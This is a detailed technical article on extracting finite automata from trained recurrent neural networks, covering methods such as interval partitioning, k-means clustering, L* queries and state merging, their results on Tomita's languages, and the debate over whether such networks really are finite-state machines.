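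First-order networks can nevertheless match second-order ones on problems like Tomita's. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Manolios and Fanelli, 1994) reports comparable results for them, including on strings much longer than those in the training set. It also reports that a network could become a true finite automaton if it trained for long enough. Second-order connections therefore seem to make these languages easier to learn without being necessary. More recent studies, such as *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), have compared newer recurrent architectures on all seven languages.

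## How is a finite automaton extracted from a trained network?

A network can classify thousands of test strings correctly and still follow a slightly different rule, like the network for language 1 that failed on a string of one hundred 1s. Automaton extraction turns the network into a transition table, which a researcher can compare with the correct minimal automaton. The cluster analysis of the Reber networks did part of this by grouping similar hidden states, but it did not record which group each symbol leads to from each group.

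### Dividing the hidden states into boxes

Giles and colleagues divided the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. For a network with N hidden units, this gives qᴺ boxes, and each box is a possible state of the automaton. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the full procedure:

1. Put the network in its initial hidden state. The box that contains this hidden state becomes the start state of the automaton.
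2. From there, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet in turn, and draw an arrow to the box that contains the new hidden state.
3. If the search has not reached that box before, add it to the automaton as a new state, and keep the hidden state that reached it as its representative.
4. Repeat step 2 from the representative of each new box, until every state has an arrow for every symbol.
5. Mark a state as accepting if the network's answer unit is above 0.5 in the representative.
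6. Minimise the automaton by merging all states that no continuation can tell apart.

The search must end because the number of boxes is finite, and it usually reaches only a few of them. In an example by Omlin and Giles with two units and q = 3, it reached six of the nine boxes, and minimisation produced the automaton for Tomita's language 4. Step 3 is approximate because many different hidden states can fall into the same box, but the search follows only the first one it reaches.

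### Extracting parity by hand

A second-order network with two hidden units, A and B, is enough to show each step. These weights make it compute odd parity:

on 0: A′ = σ(10A − 5B), B′ = σ(4B)

on 1: A′ = σ(−10A + 5B), B′ = σ(0.5B)

A is the answer unit, and the network starts with A = 0 and B = 1. With q = 3, a value is low if it is below 1/3, high if it is above 2/3, and middle otherwise. The search starts from the initial state and finds four boxes.

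| State | Box (A, B) | Representative | After 0 | After 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | low, high | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.01, 0.98: state 1 | 0.99, 0.62: state 2 | No |
| 2 | high, middle | 0.99, 0.62 | 1.00, 0.92: state 3 | 0.00, 0.58: state 4 | Yes |
| 3 | high, high | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.98: state 3 | 0.00, 0.61: state 4 | Yes |
| 4 | low, middle | 0.00, 0.58 | 0.05, 0.91: state 1 | 0.95, 0.57: state 2 | No |

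States 1 and 4 both reject, and their transitions lead to the same states, so they can merge. States 2 and 3, which both accept, can merge too. This leaves the two-state automaton for odd parity. Unit B tracked only whether the last symbol was a 1, which doesn't affect whether a string belongs to the language, so minimisation removed the distinction.

With q = 2, B is always in the upper half of its range, so the search finds only two boxes and produces the same automaton directly.

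### A ten-state grammar the experimenters had not seen

Giles and colleagues tested the method on the randomly generated ten-state automaton described earlier, without looking at it first. They extracted automata from the trained networks using several values of q. They got the same ten-state automaton from one of the ten-unit networks with q = 2 and from the six-unit network with q = 2, 3 and 4. The other settings all gave different automata, most with more than 100 states. The researchers guessed that the small recurring automaton was the right one, and when they checked, it matched the hidden grammar exactly.

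The extracted automaton was more accurate than the networks, which all made some errors, usually on less than 1% of the test strings. A likely reason is that small deviations in a network's hidden state can build up over a long string until the answer changes. They cannot build up in the automaton, because every step starts again from the hidden state that represents a box. Extraction can correct a network's errors as well as describe its behaviour, which is one reason researchers dispute whether the automaton is really in the network.

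The group also extracted automata during training, from a network with four hidden units that was learning language 4. The automata had few states at first, then many more, and finally settled at the correct four, whatever the value of q.

### Choosing the number of intervals

Omlin and Giles looked for a way to choose q without knowing the grammar. They used another random ten-state automaton and five training sets of different sizes, and trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on each set. They extracted automata from every network, using q from 2 to 10, and discarded any automaton that misclassified a training string. Several different automata often remained. In every case, the one with the smallest q also had the fewest states.

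The table gives average error rates for the networks, for these smallest automata, and for the other automata that fitted the training strings.

| Training strings | Up to 15 symbols: network | Up to 15 symbols: smallest automaton | 1,000 symbols: network | 1,000 symbols: smallest automaton | 1,000 symbols: other automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
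| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

Omlin and Giles therefore recommend starting with q = 2 and raising it until an automaton fits all the training strings. This works well if the network has learned most of the language. When the network was trained on 100 strings or fewer, all the automata misclassified more than a third of the test strings, and the choice of q made little difference. The paper's conclusion that the smallest automaton always did best is slightly too strong. After training on 50 strings, the others did marginally better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

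Part of the improvement over the networks may come from the preference for small automata, which also helped Tomita's hill-climbing program.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, which is the method's main weakness. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried it on networks with 50 or more units, where even q = 2 gives at least 2⁵⁰ boxes, about a million billion. After 1,000 seconds the search had not produced a complete automaton for any network. The partial automata often had over 60,000 states, and almost every string of 1,000 symbols reached a state with no arrow for the next symbol.

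### Clustering

Clustering avoids this growth by drawing boundaries only where hidden states occur. The usual method is k-means, which starts with K points as centres. It assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran many strings through a trained network and clustered the hidden states it reached after each symbol. For each cluster and symbol, they counted how often each cluster came next and kept only the most frequent transition. They then minimised the resulting automaton as before.

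Extraction by clustering needs a sample of strings that leads the network through all its important states, and a suitable number of clusters, K. If K is smaller than the number of states in the language's minimal automaton, extraction cannot succeed. A K that is too large does less harm, because minimisation can merge the surplus states. Keeping only the most frequent transition for each cluster and input symbol guarantees a deterministic automaton, but it also obscures cases where hidden states in the same cluster lead to different clusters on the same symbol.

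### Querying the network

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a finite automaton by querying a "teacher", which can be a person, a program or a trained network. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies. Finding the smallest automaton for a fixed list of strings is NP-hard, but L* can choose its own strings, and its running time grows polynomially with the number of states.

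Suppose the teacher is a network that has learned Tomita's language 2, repetitions of 10. The first membership queries show that it accepts the empty string and rejects 0, 1, 00 and 01. Two states are enough to explain these answers, so L* proposes an automaton that accepts only the empty string. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 10, which the network accepts.

The proposed automaton put the strings 0 and 1 in the same state because the network rejects both. But appending a 0 distinguishes them, since the network accepts 10 and rejects 00. L* therefore adds a column to its table that records whether the network accepts each string followed by a 0.

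| String | Accepted? | Accepted with a 0 added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | Yes | No | start |
| 0 | No | No | trap |
| 1 | No | Yes | new state |
| 00 | No | No | trap |
| 01 | No | No | trap |
| 10 | Yes | No | start |
| 11 | No | No | trap |

The string 1 now has a combination of answers that no other state has, so it becomes a third state. From this state, a 0 leads back to the start and a 1 leads to the trap, as the rows for 10 and 11 show. L* then proposes the correct minimal automaton, after one counterexample and membership queries on 11 different strings.

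With a network as teacher, membership queries are easy to answer by running the string through the network. Equivalence queries are generally intractable, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains in extending the method to transformers. One could test random strings instead, but if the automaton is nearly right, finding an error may take a long time.

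Weiss and colleagues search for errors in the automaton proposed by L* by comparing it with a second, rougher automaton built from the network's hidden states. At first the second automaton has a single box containing every hidden state. The program explores the two automata side by side. If the network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. If two strings share a box but lead to different states of the proposed automaton, some continuation must distinguish those states, so the program adds it to both strings and runs them through the network. Either the network classifies one of them differently from the proposed automaton, which gives a counterexample, or the box is too coarse and the program splits it. The process ends when the two automata agree.

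Every counterexample found this way is a string that the network classifies differently from the proposed automaton, so the final automaton never has more states than the network's own language requires. But it may have too few, because the two automata can agree while both differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues reduced this risk by making the first split much finer than the later ones. They also supplied one accepted and one rejected string at the start so the process could not end with a single state.

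In a test on 54 networks, each trained on a different random regular language, with a limit of 30 seconds, the method produced exactly the right automaton in 36 cases. In one case it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

A failed extraction can also be informative. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The search for counterexamples found within seconds that it also accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign, while 400 seconds of random testing found no errors. After about three minutes, L* had built an automaton with 134 states, but it did little better than chance on the training strings, and the extraction ran out of time. The researchers suspected that no small automaton could describe the network.

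### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extract an automaton without equivalence queries or a preset number of states. They run a few hundred strings through the network and build a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each distinct prefix of those strings. For the string 110, for example, it has states for the empty string, 1, 11 and 110. The tree records the network's answer at each state but cannot handle strings outside it.

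The program then merges two states if the network gives the same answer at both and their hidden states h and h′ point in nearly the same direction:

h · h′ / (|h| |h′|) > 1 − κ

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and κ is a small tolerance, usually 0.01. In a network for odd parity, the hidden state after reading 11 should be close to the initial state. Merging these two states turns the branch into a loop, so the automaton can read strings of any length.

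If the tolerance κ is too large, the program merges states that should stay separate. For language 2, a tolerance of 0.5 gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A tolerance of 0.01 left many redundant states, but minimisation removed them, so a small tolerance is safer than a large one.

### How well do these methods recover Tomita's languages?

| Study | Networks | Method | Correct automata |
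|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2017 | second-order | k-means, K from 3 to 15 | 75% of extractions on average |
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | five types | k-means, K from 3 to 15 | languages 5 and 6 only from two types |
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU | L* | all seven languages |
| Merrill and Tsilivis | Elman | state merging | languages 1 to 6 every time, language 7 in three of five runs |
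| Merrill and Tsilivis | Elman | k-means, K = 20 | languages 1 to 6 |

In the 2017 study, Wang and colleagues trained ten second-order networks per language from different initial hidden states and extracted 13 automata from each. They counted an automaton as correct if it classified every test string correctly. The share of correct automata ranged from 50% for language 3 to 100% for language 1. Because no training or test string was shorter than three symbols, some automata counted as correct had extra states that dealt with length. Those for language 3, for example, had six states instead of five.

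The researchers blame the result for language 3 on values of K that were too small, but this explains only some of the failures. Although a six-state automaton is impossible with K = 3, 4 or 5, those values account for only 23% of the extractions, and half of all the extractions failed. Extractions with larger values of K also often failed to separate the states.

In an extreme case from the same study, the extracted automaton was more accurate than its network. After 40 epochs of training on language 4, the network classified all the short test strings correctly, but fewer than 1% of 200-symbol strings. Nearly all random strings of that length contain 000, so the network must have accepted almost everything. The automaton extracted from it made no errors on the test strings.

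An extracted automaton can be more accurate than its network on long strings and still be incorrect. This happened with two small networks, for Tomita languages 3 and 4. Most long strings break the rules of these languages, so an automaton that wrongly rejects some valid strings loses little accuracy.

The 2018 study compared second-order networks with Elman networks, LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and multiplicative integration networks. GRUs resemble LSTMs but have no separate memory cells. Multiplicative integration networks multiply the contributions of the old state and the new symbol, which makes them a compromise between first-order and second-order networks. All five types learned their training strings perfectly, but for languages 5 and 6 only the second-order and multiplicative integration networks yielded a correct automaton. In other cases, the extracted automata were often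 nearly correct. For language 2, automata from Elman networks were close to 100% accurate, but only about one in ten was exactly right.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the states of LSTMs and GRUs may not form groups that k-means can separate by distance. Weiss and colleagues' results support this, because L* recovered languages 5 and 6 from GRUs in under two seconds each. So if k-means fails on such a network, that is not evidence that the network failed to learn the language.

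Merrill and Tsilivis used k-means as a comparison for their own method, and it recovered Tomita languages 1 to 6 from Elman networks. Their networks received the correct answer after every symbol and trained on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols. The networks in the 2018 study received one answer per string and trained on strings of at most 16 symbols. Merrill and Tsilivis did not test which differences mattered.

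One experiment tested the effect of longer training on extraction. The networks reached perfect accuracy within two epochs but continued to train for 20 more. For language 6, extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings from a network trained for 20 epochs than from one trained for two, although both classified perfectly. With longer training, the automata also tended to have fewer states before minimisation, which suggests that redundant hidden states had moved closer together. This may happen because the weights keep growing during training and push the units towards their extreme values, leaving fewer distinct hidden states.

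Tomita language 7 was the hardest in Merrill and Tsilivis's experiments. The automata extracted by state merging were still 99.6% accurate on average, but those extracted by k-means were only 57% accurate.

### Networks with discrete states

Another option is to give the network discrete states, so that extraction only has to read them off. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, add k learned vectors s₁, …, sₖ to an ordinary recurrent network. At each step, the network computes a provisional hidden state u, compares it with all of these vectors, and replaces it with a weighted average of them:

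αᵢ = exp(u · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(u · sⱼ / τ)

h = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ

The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and a lower temperature τ puts more of the weight on the best match. As τ approaches 0, the network becomes a finite automaton with at most k states. In practice τ = 1 was low enough. Wang and Niepert extracted the correct minimal automaton for languages 1 to 4 and 7, and the network used only as many of its 50 vectors as each language required. They left out languages 5 and 6 because an ordinary GRU had not learned them within an hour. Their results therefore don't show whether discrete states help with those two languages, on which k-means had failed most clearly.

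Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract an automaton from a network that has already been trained. They train a second, small network to compress each hidden state into a code of 8 or 16 units, each with the value −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the hidden state from that code. They then insert this network into the recurrent loop, so all information about the past has to pass through the code. Each distinct code that occurs is a state of the automaton.

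For languages 1 to 4 and 7, minimisation gave the correct automaton with both code sizes. For language 5, the 16-unit code produced 316 states, which minimisation reduced to the correct four, but the 8-unit code still had 115 states after minimisation and was only 96% accurate. For language 6, extraction failed with both sizes, giving 12 and 11 states where three are enough. The original network for language 6 was only 99% accurate, so the compression was not the only source of error. The paper's text mentions only language 6 as an exception, although its results also show the 8-unit code failing on language 5.

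Koul and colleagues developed the method for policy networks, which choose actions, and also applied it to Atari games. The machine extracted from a network that played Pong perfectly had only three states, one for each action. Each type of image led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the network was not using its memory. For Bowling, the extracted machine repeated a fixed series of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

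### Transducers and tree automata

Recent work has extended extraction to machines that do more than accept or reject strings. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) extracts transducers, which write an output as they read. For example, a transducer can read "run" and a label for the third person singular, and write "runs". An expert needs about 40 hours to build such a transducer by hand for a single language.

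The researchers align the letters of each input with those of its output. They then train an Elman network, which predicts each piece of output from its hidden state and the next input symbol. A penalty on large weights helps the hidden states form stable groups. After training, they cluster the hidden states with k-means and split any cluster in which the same symbol often leads to different outputs or different next clusters. They run artificial inputs through the network to cover transitions missing from the training data.

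On new words in 22 languages, the extracted machines produced 38% to 99% of the inflected forms correctly, depending on the language. In nine languages they came within five percentage points of machines built by experts, and in two of these, Cebuano and Tajik, they scored the same. They did better than OSTIA, an older algorithm, in every language except Swahili. OSTIA doesn't use a network and merges states whenever no training example forbids it, so this suggests that the network's hidden states contain useful information about which states to merge. However, the extracted machines are much larger than necessary. The one for Cebuano has 280 states, while the expert's has 30.

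Predicting pronunciation from spelling was harder, with accuracy between 6% and 60%. The network processes letters from left to right and has to output a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before it receives the vowel that determines that sound.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use queries to learn tree automata, which process branching structures, such as nested brackets, where a finite automaton processes a sequence. They use only the network's yes-or-no answers and never look at its hidden states, so the method also works on transformers. For the i-th equivalence query, they compare the automaton with the network on

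n(i) = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

random trees. The probability of accepting an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of trees is then at most δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, the first check takes 369 trees. Weiss and colleagues could offer no such guarantee, but this one applies only to trees drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

Da Silva and Yovine build on an earlier method that assumes, without testing, that a network rejects all badly nested strings. They tested this assumption on a transformer trained on matching brackets. The earlier method extracted an automaton with two states. When they also queried badly nested strings, the automaton grew to as many as 53 states, because the transformer accepted some of those strings.

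## Is the trained network really a finite automaton?

Extraction with boxes or clusters always produces a finite automaton, because the number of boxes or clusters is finite. It would do so even if no finite automaton could match the network's answers. Successful extraction therefore does not show that the network itself works like an automaton.

The dispute is about whether a trained network's hidden states fall into a few groups that follow an automaton's transition table for strings of any length. Every network that runs on a computer is trivially a finite automaton, because the computer stores each activation with a limited number of digits. But even two 32-bit hidden units allow 2⁶⁴ states, and a transition table of that size is too large to help explain what the network does.

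### Fixed points, cycles and the parity network

A network that keeps reading the same symbol applies the same function to its hidden state at each step, which makes it a dynamical system. Pollack distinguishes three kinds of long-run behaviour. The state can settle at a fixed point, which the function leaves unchanged. It can cycle through several values, or it can keep moving without ever repeating, as in chaos. An attractor is the set of states that a system approaches in the long run, and a bifurcation is a change in the number or kind of attractors when the weights change slightly.

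A single unit is enough to show why this matters for odd parity. Suppose the unit starts at x = 0, for an even number of 1s, and on each 1 computes

x′ = σ(−w(x − ½))

During a run of 1s, the unit should alternate between high and low. The value ½ is a fixed point, and near it each step multiplies the distance from ½ by −w/4. With w = 3, the values after one to five 1s are 0.82, 0.28, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.59, so a threshold of ½ separates odd from even. But after twenty 1s the value is only about 0.001 away from ½, and a threshold of 0.51 would put odd and even runs of that length on the same side. With w = 5, the unit settles into alternating between 0.86 and 0.14 for as long as the 1s continue. The bifurcation between these two behaviours is at w = 4.

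Pollack observed such a change in a network with two state units, an answer unit and 18 weights. He trained it on 13 strings, saved the weights after every epoch, and later tested each version on runs of up to twenty-five 1s. Between epochs 60 and 80, the network became better at separating short strings. At epoch 84, its output on long runs still approached a single value. At epoch 85, it approached a cycle of two values, one for runs of odd length and one for runs of even length. The two values were close together at first, but further training quickly moved them apart, and after about 200 epochs the network classified much longer strings correctly.

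Pollack called this "induction by phase transition". At epoch 85 the network became able to handle parity for strings of every length, although its weights hardly changed.

Runs of 1s test only half of the rule, however. On a 0, the network must stay in its current state, so it needs two separate attractors for runs of 0s. In *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Horne and colleagues report that, in general, their trained networks had an attracting fixed point for a symbol that leads from an automaton state back to itself, and an attracting cycle for a symbol that leads round several states. Without the attractor, a region of hidden states can act as an automaton state for a while and then stop doing so as the symbol repeats. Extraction can still recover the correct automaton from such a network, which helps explain how an extracted automaton can be perfect on long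 strings that its network gets wrong.

### Pollack's fractal plots

Pollack expected the hidden states of his networks for the Tomita languages to form a few clumps, one for each automaton state. He plotted the hidden states the networks reached on all binary strings up to length 10. The networks for languages 1 and 4 had the clumps he expected. Those for languages 2 and 5 had long, narrow clumps, which he thought could also count as states. But for languages 3, 6 and 7, the points formed intricate patterns without clear clumps.

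He also counted the distinct states of the network for language 7 at finer and finer resolution, and the number kept growing. He estimated the correlation dimension of the set of states at 1.4. As ε shrinks, the number of pairs of points closer than ε falls in proportion to ε^D, where D is the correlation dimension. D is 0 for a finite set of points, 1 for a line and 2 for a surface. A value between whole numbers suggests a fractal, a set with similar structure at every scale. Pollack concluded that these three networks were, in theory, machines with infinitely many states.

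Infinitely many hidden states do not rule out a regular language, though. Take a system with one number x, which starts at 0 and changes as follows:

on 0: x′ = x/3

on 1: x′ = x/3 + 2/3

The system's values form a fractal, the Cantor set, and no two strings that begin with a 1 lead to the same value. If the system accepts when x > 0.5, it accepts exactly the strings that end in 1, and an automaton needs only two states to do the same. If the threshold is 0.8, it accepts exactly the strings that end in 11, and an automaton needs three. Both thresholds fall in gaps of the fractal. But if the threshold is a point of the fractal whose base-3 digits never settle into a repeating pattern, no finite automaton accepts the same strings as the system, even though the hidden states have not changed.

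Pollack also hypothesized that the position of the threshold determines the class of the language. The language would be regular if the threshold falls between separate fixed points or cycles, and would belong to a more complex class if the threshold cuts through a fractal or chaotic region. He did not prove this.

Fractal states are not a sign of learning either. Tiño and Hammer (2003) proved in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* that networks with small initial weights produce fractal clusters of states even before training, when they read strings from a finite-state diagram. The variety of the input limits the dimension of these clusters.

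### Does the automaton stop growing?

In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) describe a test of whether a network's language is regular. They begin with two regions of hidden states, those the network accepts and those it rejects. If a symbol leads from one region into several, they split that region according to where the symbol leads, and they repeat this until no region needs splitting. If the process ends, each symbol leads from each region into exactly one region, and the regions form an automaton that gives the same answers as the network on every string. If the language is not regular, the splitting never ends.

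A computer can only approximate this, so they put a grid over the hidden states and rounded each new state to the nearest grid point. Any one grid has finitely many points, so the process must end even if the network is not regular. They therefore compared the sizes of the automata produced by a 200 × 200 grid and a 500 × 500 grid. If the network is regular, the automaton should stop growing as the grid gets finer; otherwise it should keep growing.

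They trained networks with two state units on Tomita's lists, leaving out the empty string. Unlike Pollack before them, they used the complete gradient and let training adjust the starting state.

| Language | Epochs to learn the list | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | After more training | States in the minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | not regular after 10,000 epochs | 3 |
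| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | not regular after 10,000 epochs | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 states by epoch 400 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | – | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 states by epoch 600 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | not regular after 10,000 epochs | 5 |

At epoch 371, the fine grid gave an automaton with 2,564 states for the language 4 network. At epoch 372, the process ended in three steps with Tomita's four-state automaton, although the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004. The first step separated accepted from rejected states. The second picked out the accepted states from which one more 0 leads to rejection, and the third picked out those from which two more 0s do. Tomita's short list was therefore enough for a network to learn language 4, even though all of Watrous and Kuhn's networks had failed on it.

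Blair and Pollack counted the network for language 5 as regular, but this is their weakest case. The two grids gave automata of different sizes, so the number of states had not converged. If seven is correct, the network had learned a different regular language, because the process merges redundant states and language 5 needs only four. The network's hidden states also formed no visible clusters, so the absence of clusters in a plot does not rule out an automaton.

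The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 classified every string on their lists correctly, so more training on the same strings was unlikely to change them much. Blair and Pollack concluded that a non-regular language may be simpler for such a network than the regular one Tomita intended, and suggested that larger training sets might prevent networks from learning the non-regular one instead. They described their results as strong evidence rather than proof, because a grid can miss details smaller than its spacing.

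### Does the observer choose the automaton?

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) raised two objections to extraction, the first of which concerns chaos. Kolen started a network with three state units from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, the points lay on both sides of the output threshold, and after fifty they had spread over the whole attractor. In a chaotic network, a box, however small, can contain hidden states that later lead to different outputs and so cannot count as one automaton state.

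His second objection is that the observer's choice of regions determines what kind of machine appears. He imagined a point moving round a circle at constant speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the point is on the right and l if it is on the left. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. The strings from all possible speeds form a language that no finite automaton recognises, because a machine would have to count the r's. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same motion produces a language in a still more complex class.

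Kolen's first objection is a warning, but his network had no grammar to learn, so it does not show how often training leads to chaos. His second objection does less damage to the Tomita experiments. A single point moving at one speed produces at most three different strings, and the complex language appears only when the observer collects strings from many points. A classification network also has an answer unit, which divides its hidden states into accepted and rejected ones. Blair and Pollack derived all their other regions from this division, so they had to choose only the grid.

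The objection has more force for next-symbol prediction, where the experimenter chooses the threshold. After the start symbol, one of the Reber networks gave T an activation of 0.53 and P 0.38. Both letters count as legal at the threshold of 0.3, but at 0.5 the network would reject every string that begins with P.

Kolen did not object to extraction as an engineering method. If someone trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network, it doesn't matter how the network worked.

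### What untrained networks can and cannot do

Kolen showed that a network with random, untrained weights can already group Reber strings by their last two letters, which determine the node of the grammar. An automaton extracted from those groups might therefore be correct even though the network has learned nothing. Tiňo and colleagues studied this bias in untrained networks by clustering a network's hidden states, counting which symbols followed each cluster, and using the counts to predict the next symbol. With small untrained weights, this method produces essentially a Markov model that uses more of the past where many similar histories occur, and a trained network has to beat that baseline.

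The bias cannot explain success on the Tomita languages in the same way. None of the seven can be recognised from a fixed number of recent symbols. Language 4, for example, includes any string of 1s but excludes the same string with 000 in front. In an untrained network with small weights, each shared 1 brings the hidden states for these two strings closer together. With enough 1s, the states become practically identical, and the network can no longer produce clearly different outputs for the two strings.

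To classify long strings correctly, the network must therefore leave this shrinking regime during training. In the one-unit parity example, that happens at w = 4. If clusters in a parity network persist on long strings, they are therefore better evidence of a finite automaton than the same clusters in a Reber network, which prove little.

### What must a reliable network contain?

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states like the states of the minimal automaton. "Robustly" means that the network gives the right answers even if a little noise disturbs its hidden state at each step. The textbook page *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* restates this to mean that each automaton state must have its own region of hidden states, which cannot overlap with the others. Each region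 must also have some volume, so it cannot be just a point or a thin line.

In the simplest case, noise can move the hidden state by up to ε in any direction. All the states within ε of the intended one must then lead to the same future answers, so each automaton state needs its own ball of radius ε. Only a limited number of these balls fit into a bounded space without overlapping. For one unit with values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 50.

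Conversely, a network with such noise can perform only finite-state computations, because it has room for only finitely many distinguishable states. Casey's first proof of this contained an error, which Casey (1998) corrected in *Correction to Proof*. Pollack's machines with infinitely many states could not use them all under noise.

The theorem answers much of Kolen's first objection. If a network robustly runs an automaton, chaos may move the hidden state within a region but cannot move it into a region that represents a different automaton state. Blair and Pollack note that extraction with equal boxes will also succeed if the boxes are small enough. But the theorem applies only if the network is reliable on strings of every length, and testing strings of up to 15 symbols does not establish that.

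### Networks built to run an automaton

Such networks do exist, since one can construct them without training. Omlin and Giles, in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, program the automaton's transition table into a second-order network, with one unit for each automaton state, weights of +H or −H, and a constant input of −H/2 to every unit. A unit that has to hold its value then computes

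x′ = σ(H(x − ½))

If H is 4 or less, every starting value drifts towards ½ and the memory fades. Above 4, there are two attracting fixed points, one high and one low. The low one is 0.14 for H = 5 and 0.007 for H = 10.

Units that should be off still contribute a little because their output is never exactly 0, and in a large automaton these contributions can add up and switch on a wrong unit. A larger H prevents this. Omlin and Giles built a network for a random automaton with 100 states and tested it on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. It made no errors once H exceeded 6.3. In their worst-case analysis, an H of 10.4 guarantees correct answers on strings of any length.

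That figure is too low to guarantee this for every automaton with 100 states. Suppose that, on some symbol, 99 of the states lead to state A and the hundredth leads back to itself. If the network is in the hundredth state and the symbol repeats, then with H = 10.4 the combined contributions of the units that should be off are enough to switch on the unit for A as well. But these contributions shrink exponentially as H grows, so every finite automaton has some value of H that is large enough.

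Omlin and Giles did not claim that training would find such weights. In *Efficient encodings of finite automata in discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada say that trained networks usually show finite-state behaviour only up to a certain string length.

### Reading the automaton's state from the hidden units

Another way to look for an automaton in a trained network is to try to decode the automaton's state from the network's. *Representing Formal Languages* (2019) tested whether a linear function of the hidden units could identify the state the minimal automaton would be in after reading the same string. The function did this well only after the experimenters combined small sets of automaton states into groups. It could then identify the automaton's group, but not always the state within it.

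This is weaker than a match with the minimal automaton. A network that could not distinguish two of that automaton's states would make mistakes, but a network may distinguish them in a way that a linear function cannot detect. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, therefore tested piecewise linear boundaries, which can bend around a group of hidden states.

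Even when decoding succeeds, the network may not use all the information the decoder finds. For Reber's grammar, a decoder could probably identify the node from an untrained network, since the last two letters are enough. Researchers also need to check where each symbol moves the hidden states. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) plots these movements for a network trained on Tomita's language 3, separately for each cluster and each symbol.

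### How small networks become state machines

In a recent study, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every epoch as a network learned to report a string's parity after each symbol. At first the automaton had few states, with random outputs. It then grew into a tree that fitted the training strings but did not capture the parity rule. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until the automaton was finite and the network was correct on all the data, including strings outside the training set. Merrill and Tsilivis's extraction method builds a tree and merges its states in much the same way, but in van Rossem and Saxe's network the states merged during training.

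Gradient descent tends to bring together the hidden states of strings that require the same answer, because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state. If the network already gets one such string right, moving another string's hidden state towards that of the first also moves its output towards the correct answer.

Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained a network with two hidden units to add binary numbers. The network reads one pair of digits at a time, starting with the lowest, and must store whether to carry a 1. The usual training error keeps falling as the network becomes more certain of answers that are already right, so training can make the weights very large. Anselmi replaced it with an error that is zero when the probability of the correct digit is between 0.90 and 0.98, and positive again above 0.98.

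When the training data included all 256 sums of two numbers of up to four digits, the error fluctuated for thousands of epochs, then fell from about 0.001 to zero between epochs 8,716 and 8,717. Reaching zero error with only 16 sums took more than 300,000 epochs and a modified training method. The trained networks made no mistakes on any sum of numbers of up to 14 digits.

Anselmi interprets the sudden drop as a phase transition, like the one in Pollack's parity network. The drop alone is weak evidence of that, because this error becomes exactly zero as soon as the last prediction enters the permitted range. Applying Blair and Pollack's test just before and just after the drop would be more informative.

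### When has a network learned the automaton?

The claim is justified if one can assign a region of hidden states to each automaton state and show that four conditions hold. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states them formally. The regions must not overlap, the network must start in the region for the start state, its answer must be correct everywhere in each region, and a symbol that leads from state q to state r must take every point in q's region into r's region. The network is then right on strings of every length, because each step starts and ends in the correct region. If the points also land some distance inside the boundary, small rounding errors do not move them out of the region.

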